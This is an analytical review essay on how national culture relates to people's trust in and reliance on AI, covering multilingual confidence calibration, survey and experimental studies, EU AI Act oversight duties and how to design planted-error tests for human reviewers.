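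The remaining problem may lie more in local knowledge than in language. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer questions and then estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions included English trivia, the same trivia in Marathi (a language of western India), and 201 questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had reported. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' stated confidence and how often they were right.

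| | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 19 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 12 | 26 |

On the local questions, GPT-5.4's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 58% of the time, and Claude's only 62%. Chance would give 50%. On English trivia, the figures were 61% and 70%. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways too. Switching to English may not help, since *MlingConf* (2025) found that models estimated their confidence better on culture-specific questions asked in the related language.

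Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of smaller models that anyone can download and found that confidence was still significantly better calibrated in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. The difference between English and French was not significant.

Even newer models don't use phrases like "it is likely" to express a consistent level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated a model's confidence from how consistently it repeated an answer. They then used the average confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions to predict the confidence behind it on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 on a different task. A user who has learned to interpret GPT-5's hedges on trivia questions may therefore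 misread them on other tasks.

Differences between languages can also come from the test. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-point gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions for ten small models. An automated grader the team had considered using would have shown a gap of only 4 points. The team also found major defects in 38 of the 144 exam items they checked, although professionals had translated the exam. In 23 of the 38, the answer options no longer matched the original. Rathi and colleagues used machine translation for their French, German and Mandarin exam questions, so some of GPT-4o's extra errors may have come from faults in the questions. Sapenov and Savelka found that machine translation did not lower scores, but their finding covers only 25 questions.

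### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

People also rely on AI for writing tasks that have no single right answer. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues had Japanese and American employees write three emails in their own language to an imagined boss. The employees had to ask for a favour, disagree with a decision or refuse a task. They wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could press a button for a ready-made draft and edit it. One draft was direct, a style the researchers associate with the United States, and the other was indirect and apologetic, as they expected of Japanese office email.

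The researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft. The 86 Japanese participants averaged 0.904 with the indirect draft and 0.869 with the direct one, a statistically significant difference of about five words in a 150-word email. The 89 Americans averaged 0.945 with the direct draft and 0.937 with the indirect one, but that difference was not significant.

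Americans therefore seem to have relied on the drafts slightly more, but these averages include only people who asked for both drafts, which 96.6% of the Japanese participants and 64.0% of the Americans did. If emails written without a draft count as zero, draft words made up at least 86% of the average Japanese email and at most about 70% of the average American one.

Sakai and colleagues suggest that attitudes may explain who pressed the button, based on Pew's finding that 50% of Americans and 28% of Japanese were more concerned than excited about AI. Some Americans who declined gave reasons that fit this explanation, such as "I don't trust AI in cases that touch on very intricate matters." But in the 47-country survey, Japanese willingness to rely on AI had fallen to 21%, and on that basis one would have expected the opposite result.

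People's final emails moved much further from their usual style when the draft was in the other culture's style. This is largely to be expected, because people kept about nine-tenths of the draft, so the email ended up close to it whatever their usual style was. The result doesn't show that people are especially bad at resisting a draft in an unfamiliar style.

None of this measures overreliance, because the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts or judge any draft wrong. A Japanese employee who keeps more of a suitably polite draft may be judging correctly which sentences need changing. The score also misses the edits that matter most. Someone who corrects one wrong date in a 150-word draft still scores above 0.99, and someone who deletes half the draft and adds nothing scores 1. To measure overreliance, researchers could put a wrong date in some of the drafts and count how many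 people send it, however much they rewrite the rest.

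## Studies that ask people whether they would rely on AI

The studies that most directly connect culture with reliance on AI describe a situation to people in several countries and ask what they would do. This is much cheaper than having them all perform a task with planted errors, but people face no consequences for a hypothetical answer, and most of the questions have no right answer.

### Managers in tight and loose cultures

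Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026), in *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, studied whether managers' reliance on AI depends on *cultural tightness*. Tight cultures have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while loose cultures leave more to individual discretion. They gave 172 managers in seven countries a *vignette* (a short description of an imaginary situation) in which AI could help with a strategic business decision.

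Managers in tighter cultures relied more on AI, and a government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. Cerar and colleagues explain that people in tight cultures internalise rules set from above, so official approval should carry more weight with them.

The endorsement result supports this explanation better than the overall difference does. Almost any difference between the tight and loose countries could produce more reliance, but a rival explanation would also have to explain the effect of endorsement. Confidence in government, for example, might explain both, since an endorsement is unlikely to persuade people who distrust the endorser.

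Neither finding shows overreliance, because nobody carries out the decision in a vignette and there is no outcome by which to judge the AI's advice. A manager who follows AI because the government endorses it may be careless, or may reasonably assume that officials have tested it. Managers' answers about an imaginary case also can't establish how they use AI at work, although Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* introduces the study by stating that AI is "not used in the same way everywhere".

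The sample is also small for a comparison of countries. It averages about 25 managers per country, and two national averages based on 25 people each must differ by more than half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Compatriots also tend to resemble one another in ways that have nothing to do with tightness. If $n$ is the number of managers, $m$ the number per country and $r$ the correlation between compatriots' answers, the effective sample size for comparing countries is roughly

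$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the 172 managers provide about as much information as 51 unrelated ones. If researchers instead correlated seven national averages with seven tightness scores, the correlation would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant.

Tightness is hard to measure. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* argues that scores on the main measure probably reflect unfounded stereotypes that people hold about their own nation, and that tightness overlaps with collectivism and correlates only weakly with most of the things it should predict. Tightness also doesn't seem to make people warmer toward every kind of AI. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* uses more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, and finds that tightness makes people like humanlike AI services less,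 apparently because it makes them more anxious about social interaction.

### Income and democracy

Other national characteristics could produce the same pattern. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared surveys from 47 countries with an index of democracy and found that people in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that people in richer countries are generally less optimistic about AI, although Singapore is an exception. It suggests that workers in richer countries may worry more about losing their jobs or know more about the risks of technology.

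Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations. A model with tightness, income and democracy would require estimating four numbers (one for each factor and a baseline) from seven national averages, so even a very good fit could be a coincidence.

### AI as doctor, teacher and companion

In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) studied far more countries. They analysed the 2023 survey of internet users in 35 countries, in which people in Nordic and Germanic countries had been the least willing to let AI take on social roles. Their analysis included 30,994 respondents, after excluding people who had completed less than half of the questionnaire.

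Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or somewhat, with a statement about using AI in each of four roles. The table shows the percentage who agreed. "Low" and "high" trust in online information mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Role for AI | Average of countries | Lowest and highest country | Low and high trust in online information | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
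| Companion | 75.7 | 50.8, 89.2 | 82.0, 90.8 | 84.7, 89.0 |
| Mental health adviser | 60.6 | 33.0, 85.9 | 56.7, 76.8 | 63.6, 71.3 |
| Child's teacher | 49.8 | 24.9, 77.4 | 38.2, 61.6 | 43.0, 56.7 |
| Doctor | 45.3 | 25.6, 71.3 | 30.4, 54.5 | 34.8, 49.3 |

The last two columns show a statistical model's predictions for otherwise typical people, so they may not match the averages in the first column. Trust in online information was the strongest individual predictor for every role. Optimism about one's own future made a smaller difference, between 5 and 11 points. Loneliness, which the researchers had expected to be the main reason for wanting an AI companion, changed the predicted share by only 0.2 points. The researchers suspect that people interpreted "companion" differently, and the question's mention of day-to-day tasks may have made many think of an assistant.

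The paper describes a scale for trust in online information that runs from 1 (completely distrust) to 5 (completely trust), but then states that higher scores indicate less trust. The researchers probably coded higher scores as more trust before the analysis, because the results make sense only that way.

After adjusting for these predictors, the model still showed a gap of nearly 30 points between the most and least willing countries. Based on the model's published statistics, however, nationality accounts for only about 15% of the remaining stable differences between respondents, and the rest are differences among people in the same country. Knowing someone's country would therefore only modestly improve a guess about their willingness.

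Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that tightness may explain some of the national gap, since Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China ranked near the top and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom near the bottom. They didn't test this, and they caution that the survey's design and weighting weren't suited to explaining why countries differ. Like Gillespie and colleagues, they also suggest that people accept AI more readily where doctors and other services are scarce.

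If people are willing to rely on AI because doctors are scarce, much of that willingness could be good judgement. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and a doctor 90%. Someone who can see a doctor this week should prefer the doctor, while someone who would otherwise get no diagnosis should accept the AI. The correct answer to the survey question depends on the person's alternatives, so a higher national percentage shows that more people are willing to rely on AI, but not that they are too willing.

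### Attitudes and stated trust in twelve countries

The surveys above compare countries, but *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) tested within each country whether people with warmer attitudes report more trust. The analysis covered 11,259 adults, surveyed in autumn 2024, who used at least one smart technology every day, such as a chatbot, a smart watch or a robot vacuum cleaner.

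People rated four favourable statements from the GAAIS, such as "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence", and then rated how much they trusted AI in general from 1 to 7. More favourable attitudes predicted more trust in all twelve countries. The standardised coefficients, adjusted for factors such as age, gender, use of AI at work and confidence in learning to use AI, ranged from 0.21 in Poland to 0.41 in Finland. Feeling closer to other people through technology also predicted more trust in every country, and in Poland and Ireland it was a stronger predictor than attitudes.

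The same relationship appears between countries. The published national averages for attitude and trust correlate at 0.90. Much of this correlation comes from Brazil and South Africa, which had the two highest averages on both measures. Without them it falls to 0.52, which is not statistically significant with ten countries. Brazilians and South Africans also reported the most trust in social media companies, which could reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

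These results are good evidence that general attitudes and stated trust are correlated, but they don't show whether that trust is misplaced, because respondents rated "AI in general" and no level of trust in something so broad is correct.

### How one questionnaire can inflate a correlation

When people report their attitude and their trust on the same questionnaire, anything that affects all their answers will make the two look related. A cheerful mood, a habit of agreeing, or a wish to seem consistent can do this. Someone who has just agreed that AI will benefit society may feel awkward rating their trust in it 2 out of 7.

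Suppose that a share $t$ of the variation in each answer comes from the opinion the question is about, a share $s$ comes from these common influences, and the rest is chance. If the two opinions truly correlate at $\rho$, and the common influences are unrelated to either opinion, the correlation between the answers is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = t\rho + s$$

Take $t = 0.6$ and $s = 0.15$. Two unrelated opinions would then appear to correlate at 0.15, and a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.27. If researchers replaced the second question with an equally precise measure of behaviour, which these influences don't touch, the 0.2 would appear as 0.12. The survey correlation would be more than twice as large, although the underlying relationship is equally strong in both cases. (Chance also weakens correlations, so with these numbers a true correlation above 0.375 would look smaller than it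 is, even on a shared questionnaire.)

A habit of giving high ratings should make warm attitudes toward AI predict trust in social media companies too. In the twelve-country data, they did in eight countries. In Finland, however, the coefficient was 0.41 for trust in AI and a nonsignificant 0.08 for trust in social media companies. In Ireland, the figures were 0.23 and 0.00. The habit therefore can't explain the results in those two countries, though it may contribute in Brazil, where the figures were 0.29 and 0.19.

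Overlap between the questions is harder to rule out. Someone who agrees that AI has many beneficial applications has already expressed some of what "I trust AI" means, so the correlation partly reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions. Measures of behaviour avoid this overlap, and their correlation with attitudes can be much weaker. In the health advice experiment by Kopka and colleagues, general propensity to trust technology had a correlation of only 0.07 with switching to the AI's advice.

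### Human and AI advice in India and the OECD

Agrawal and colleagues designed drone missions in which people had to act as well as express an opinion. Participants from India and from OECD countries each made eight decisions, four with a human expert and four with an AI. They tried to save as many people as possible in the rescue version and to minimise deaths from an attack in the defence version. The human expert or AI gave some participants advice, and for others it made the decision, which they could overrule.

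For each decision, participants had 30 seconds to choose among three options. They had to weigh how many lives an option might save against its chance of success. To use invented numbers, one option might offer an 80% chance of saving 5 people and another a 40% chance of saving 15. The second saves more people on average (6 instead of 4), but the first is more likely to save somebody. The experts recommended each of these two kinds of option half the time and never recommended a plainly poor one, so someone could reject the advice every time without making a mistake.

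The table's figures come from the published regressions, before adjustment for differences between the two samples. Higher ratings mean more trust or more responsibility.

| | India, AI | India, human | OECD, AI | OECD, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the expert's ability | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |
| Expert's responsibility for the outcome (1 to 7) | 4.49 | 5.10 | 2.60 | 4.30 |
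| Advice followed (%) | 53 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The two groups disagreed about which expert was more capable, but each group followed the human about as often as the AI. The margin of error for the difference between those rates is about 4 points in each group, so the differences in trust had at most a small effect on which expert people followed.

This is one of the few cross-cultural comparisons in which researchers measured trust and reliance in the same people, and the trust ratings were a poor guide to reliance. But the measure of reliance was crude, because participants did not choose an option before seeing the advice, and a person who ignored the expert and picked at random between the two good options would match the advice half the time. Many participants may have paid little attention to the advice, in which case their trust in the expert could have had little effect on their choices.

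The groups differed most on responsibility. Indian participants held the AI nearly two points more responsible for the outcome than OECD participants did, and they also assigned more responsibility to its programmers and sellers. But they did not rate their own responsibility significantly lower (5.85 out of 7, compared with 5.95 for OECD participants). People who feel less responsible might check an AI's advice less carefully, but blaming the AI more did not seem to come with feeling less responsible here. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society may spread responsibility across everyone involved, including the machine.

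Some of the paper's descriptions don't match its regressions. The abstract states that Indians assigned equal responsibility to both kinds of expert, but the regression shows a significant gap of 0.61 points. The text also describes moral trust as lower in India, but it is higher in the regression. These discrepancies don't affect the result for human and AI advice, on which the text and regression agree.

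### Choices with real consequences

The lives at stake in the drone missions were imaginary. Economists usually prefer *incentivised* experiments, in which participants' decisions affect how much they or others receive. When a correct answer earns money or a mistake loses it, people may rely on AI more or less than their stated opinions of it suggest.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews incentivised and field experiments from 2020 to 2026, grouped under privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and efficiency. It does not treat national culture as a separate topic. Its main argument, that appropriate reliance "cannot be inferred from use, acceptance, disclosure, or delegation alone", also applies to comparisons between countries.

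Several experiments show why hypothetical answers can mislead. Greiner and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. A survey that pays everyone the same may therefore underestimate reliance in a job with bonuses. Hüholt and Szech found that participants handed moral choices affecting real donations to an AI more often than to another person. Irlenbusch interprets this as a way to shift responsibility. Someone with that motive could rely heavily on AI without liking it or expecting it to decide well.

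Attitudes can still predict choices that cost money. Lane and colleagues auctioned artworks and found that, on average, people were willing to pay nearly the same for human and AI art. But people with positive views of technology paid extra for an AI work when they knew its origin, while those hostile to AI more strongly preferred human work. This is better evidence than a survey correlation because the bids were real. However, the study measured taste, and people can't be mistaken about which picture they like. When they judge a medical scan, evidence about what the scan shows can also influence them, not just their liking for AI.

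*Understanding Trust in AI as an Information Source* (Hazra and Serra-Garcia, 2025) comes closer to the missing cross-country test. The researchers measured trust in a language model's answers to policy-relevant questions in an experiment with more than 2,900 people in 11 countries. People in high-income countries trusted the answers less than people in low- and middle-income countries did. In the high-income countries, trust was especially low among people with right-leaning views or less education.

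This result matches the surveys on the difference between richer and poorer countries, and it is about trust in particular answers rather than in AI in general. Average trust doesn't show whether people in rich countries doubted the model's errors or its correct answers. Researchers could check this for policy questions that have a factual answer.

Hazra and Serra-Garcia also compared their results with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. Patterns of trust in the language model closely resembled those for traditional information sources and differed from those for other people. In the 35-country survey, trust in online information was the best individual predictor of willingness to use AI. People may therefore treat a chatbot more like something else to read than like a robot, and asking how much they believe what they read may be a better way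 to predict their trust in its answers than asking about machines.

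## What follows for the design of human oversight

European law will soon require people to oversee many AI systems, and the same rule will apply to workforces in 27 countries where attitudes to AI differ widely. In the 47-country survey, 54% of Hungarians were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% of Finns. A bank that uses the same AI to assess loans in Budapest and Helsinki might wonder whether its Hungarian staff need closer supervision.

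### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used to rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It divides the duties between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rule on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical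 features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. (EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate.)

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, including employers. An employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using it in the workplace. If the employer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

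None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26. It softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so that employers must help their staff learn about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

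A reviewer can know all about automation bias and still miss a wrong output. Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch or requires anyone to measure that share, although a regulator might reasonably ask for evidence that oversight is "effective". The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles and could use them to recommend such measurements.

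The Act allows oversight to differ from place to place. Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its "context of use", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could therefore add checks at an office where staff miss many errors. It is less clear whether a country's average attitude toward machines counts as context, since the text mentions neither attitudes nor nationality.

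### German and Italian professionals with a discriminatory AI

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played the part of applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

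The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score.

The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking, 708 in Germany and 703 in Italy. In the summer of 2023, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers warned people who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

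*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) compares the applicants people chose with the ones a fair AI or a generic AI recommended. People followed both AIs only weakly. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

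| Average result of the applicants | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid, chosen applicants | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Banking: points repaid, recommended applicants | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved, chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved, recommended applicants | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without an AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and having one didn't help. Following its recommendations would have paid more in both jobs. But the AI's advantage might shrink with new applicants, because the models had learned from the same 528 people the professionals were judging.

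The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, but this did not prevent discrimination. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also made Italian applicants less likely to succeed. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support that for this task.

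The conference paper also concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They did underuse the AI, but the experiment can't show algorithm aversion because it didn't compare AI advice with human advice.

### What differed between the two countries

Germans and Italians reported relying on the AI about equally, averaging 2.6 and 2.5 in banking and 2.9 and 2.8 in human resources. After adjustment for gender, sector and type of AI, the gap between countries was 0.05 points, and the published statistics make a true gap above about 0.17 unlikely. The gap between bankers and human resources staff was about 0.30, so a manager could have predicted someone's reported reliance better from their job than from their nationality.

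Even that guess would have revealed little about behaviour, because Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

The German and Italian professionals may have differed in how the generic AI affected their choices between German and Italian applicants. According to the full account, it shifted the Italians' choices against Italian applicants more than the Germans', perhaps because the Germans had already disfavoured those applicants without an AI. But according to a later passage, the AI influenced the Germans more. The samples also differed in education and experience. About 80% of the Germans had at least a master's degree, compared with 41% of the Italians, and 29% of the Germans had never used a decision support system at work, compared with 11% of the Italians. The experiment therefore gives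 no clear reason for closer oversight in one country than in the other.

The study's public data could still be used to compare overreliance directly across countries. The researchers know how every applicant performed, so they can identify the pairs in which the AI recommended the weaker applicant. Anyone could then calculate how often professionals in each country followed those recommendations.

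### Users, design and organisations

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that their employers influenced their decisions. The interviewees tended to put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. To show the organisation's influence, it compares two branches of the American military, which keeps national culture roughly constant. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are similar air defence systems, and both can fire without a human command. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode, and critics said its training emphasised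 rote drills over judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some of these, a human operator had confirmed the misidentified target.

The Navy gave its sailors more of the work of identifying aircraft, but the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. The comparison suggests that organisations can push people towards accepting or rejecting a machine's output, though it rests on a few disasters that happened under very different conditions. Some of the evidence for the Navy's caution also comes from a training manual dated three years after the shootdown.

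Kahn and colleagues illustrate the influence of design by comparing Airbus aircraft, whose software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing aircraft, whose pilots can override the warnings. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have failed. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. When an Air France Airbus lost its autopilot over the Atlantic in 2009, numerous alerts made it hard for the crew to see that the plane had stalled.

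The brief's example of users is Tesla drivers, who often learn what their cars can do by trying them. It reports that American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It recommends qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. A bank could apply all three in Budapest and Helsinki without knowing how people in either country feel about AI.

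### Who should get the extra reviewer?

Suppose the bank's two offices each review 1,000 outputs a month, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers in Helsinki catch 60 of the wrong outputs, and those in Budapest catch 75. These catch rates are invented, as is the assumption that a second reviewer would catch the same share of the errors the first missed. The table shows how many wrong outputs would get through.

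| | Helsinki | Budapest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer in each office | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Second reviewer in Budapest | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Second reviewer in Helsinki | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Second reviewer in both | 16 | 6 | 22 |

A bank that relied on national attitudes would put the second reviewer in Budapest, where people trust AI more. Choosing Helsinki instead, based on measured performance, would let five fewer errors through each month. With a difference this size, choosing the right office matters less than having a second reviewer at all.

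That is a good argument for the same oversight everywhere. A uniform rule is also easy to explain and audit, and no employee or loan applicant can complain that their counterparts abroad get better treatment. But the same oversight effort doesn't protect everyone equally. In the example, a Finnish applicant is more likely than a Hungarian one to be harmed by an uncaught error, and the uniform rule would be more wasteful if the gap between the offices were wider.

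Basing oversight on national attitude scores is attractive partly because the surveys already exist and cover countries where an employer has no data of its own. In six countries from the 47-country survey, more trust went with more self-reported unchecked use. A new office has to choose an initial level of checking, and the scores may be better than no information, even if they are only a weak guide.

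How much such a clue is worth can be expressed as a number of *planted errors*, wrong outputs that an employer deliberately slips in to see whether reviewers catch them. Let $p$ be the average catch rate, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of catch rates between offices, and $r$ the correlation between national attitude scores and those catch rates. The score then reduces uncertainty about a new office by as much as testing it with this many planted errors:

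$$n_{\text{equivalent}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2} \times \frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

Suppose offices catch 65% of planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the correlation between the national score and an office's catch rate is 0.3, the score gives about as much information about that office as testing it with two planted errors. If the correlation is 0.5, the score is equivalent to about eight, so local results should still replace it quickly. No study has established the size or even the direction of this correlation for office work, and the Turkish drone operators trusted automation least yet accepted more false alarms than the Americans did. A better starting estimate is the average catch rate at other offices that do the same work with the same system.

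Using national scores to set levels of oversight can also be unfair. A careful reviewer in Budapest would get extra supervision because of what other Hungarians told a pollster, and managers might start to see ordinary mistakes as signs of a national failing. Loan applicants in Helsinki would get less protection because Finns have a reputation for scepticism. EU law forbids discrimination between workers from member states on grounds of nationality. A rule based on an office's location differs from one based on nationality, but it would mostly affect people of one nationality, and an employer would struggle to justify it without evidence about their work.

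Assessing each office by its measured performance avoids judging staff by their compatriots. It also captures whatever affects the office's results, including workload, skill and differences between languages in how the AI expresses confidence. But it costs more, a good office can look careless in a small sample, and staff may reject more outputs to protect their scores. The most defensible policy is to set a minimum level of oversight for every office and give extra help to those that fall short of a common standard in a fair test. National data could help decide which new offices to test first.

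### A planted-error test, step by step

A test of this kind measures overreliance under ordinary working conditions.

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** Past cases that experts have settled are suitable. The errors should resemble those the system really makes, because an absurd mistake tests very little, and every office should get errors of equal difficulty.
2. **Mix them with ordinary work.** Reviewers should know that the employer runs such tests but not which outputs belong to them. The employer must also make sure that no planted error can affect a real applicant or patient.
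3. **Include correct outputs whose answers are also known.** An office that rejects everything would catch every error, and these outputs reveal how much useful advice it throws away.
4. **Record checks and catches separately.** The records should show whether the reviewer opened the evidence and what they decided. The automatic logs that the AI Act requires may not include the first of these.
5. **Compare each office with the standard.** Reviewers who accept errors without checking may need more time. Those who check and still accept them may need training or clearer evidence.
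6. **Repeat the test.** A new model, language, interface or workload can change the results.

Planting too many errors would spoil the test, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes will start to look for them. If 1% of the outputs contain planted errors, an office must review 15,000 outputs to encounter 150 planted errors.

A single round of testing may also happen to take place when people are unusually alert. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people ride in a simulated self-driving car while they watched videos. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The participants watched the road more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended, and their trust in the car recovered fully. Office reviewers may behave differently, but testing them just after a well-publicised mistake could make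 them look more vigilant than they usually are.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose one office truly catches 60% of errors and another 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each office needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.60\times0.40+0.75\times0.25\,]}{(0.75-0.60)^2} \approx 150$$

independent planted errors. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Smaller gaps require far more errors, about 1,370 per office to tell 65% from 70%.

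Results on the 150 errors are not independent, because each reviewer sees several and a careless reviewer tends to miss more than one. This shrinks the effective sample, just as similar answers from compatriots did in the study of managers. If each reviewer sees 15 errors and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.1, each office needs 2.4 times as many planted errors, or about 360, and 24 reviewers. With five errors per reviewer, it needs only 210 errors but 42 reviewers. Reusing a handful of errors creates a similar problem, because the result then depends heavily on how hard those few are to spot.

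Comparing an office with a fixed standard takes less data than comparing it with another office. If the standard is 75% and the office catches 60% of errors, about 70 independent errors are enough for the same chance of detecting the shortfall. A fixed standard also avoids ranking offices against one another. Comparing offices in 27 countries in pairs would take 351 comparisons, and about 18 would look significant even if all the offices were equally good.

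### Helping an office that misses errors

Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 emphasises, may do little by itself to reduce that bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who were warned that their generic AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as readily as others followed an AI described as fair. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the warning, because nobody used the generic AI without one.

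Requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. It also slows them down, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that such friction can change how much people rely on AI. The aircraft identification experiment used this procedure in nine countries, but since everyone who received advice had to answer first, the experiment can't show whether answering first reduced overreliance. The benefit also depends on the reviewer's skill. The German and Italian professionals chose no better than chance on their own, so their first answers would have been a poor check on the AI's.

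Interfaces can show how certain the system is, or explain its answers differently depending on its confidence. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, uncertainty indicators affect overreliance, but developers still struggle to calculate a language model's uncertainty reliably. Adding alerts doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. In December 2023, Tesla updated two million cars with more prominent warnings and the threat of suspension for inattentive drivers. Four months later, American regulators opened an investigation into the update. Kahn and colleagues note that it came without training and that drivers could ignore some of the safety features.

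The evidence for training is mixed. West Point cadets accepted fewer wrong identifications than the public, but the academy had selected as well as trained them. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% in a University of Washington hiring experiment when participants first took an implicit association test. That result concerns discrimination and doesn't show that people became better at spotting wrong outputs in general.

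Higher stakes may make people more attentive. Ebinger's participants monitored the car more and took over more often on a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and money supposedly at risk. But everyone took this drive after the easy one, so experience with the car could have contributed. The drive also combined the money with bad weather, so the effect of each is unknown.

The drone experiment tested an interface change in three countries, and showing students the conflict narrowed the gaps between countries. But the proposed routes were nearly always good, so the display mainly reduced underreliance. To test whether answering first reduces overreliance across countries, an employer could randomly assign reviewers in each country's office to answer before or after seeing the AI's output, then compare how many planted errors each group catches.
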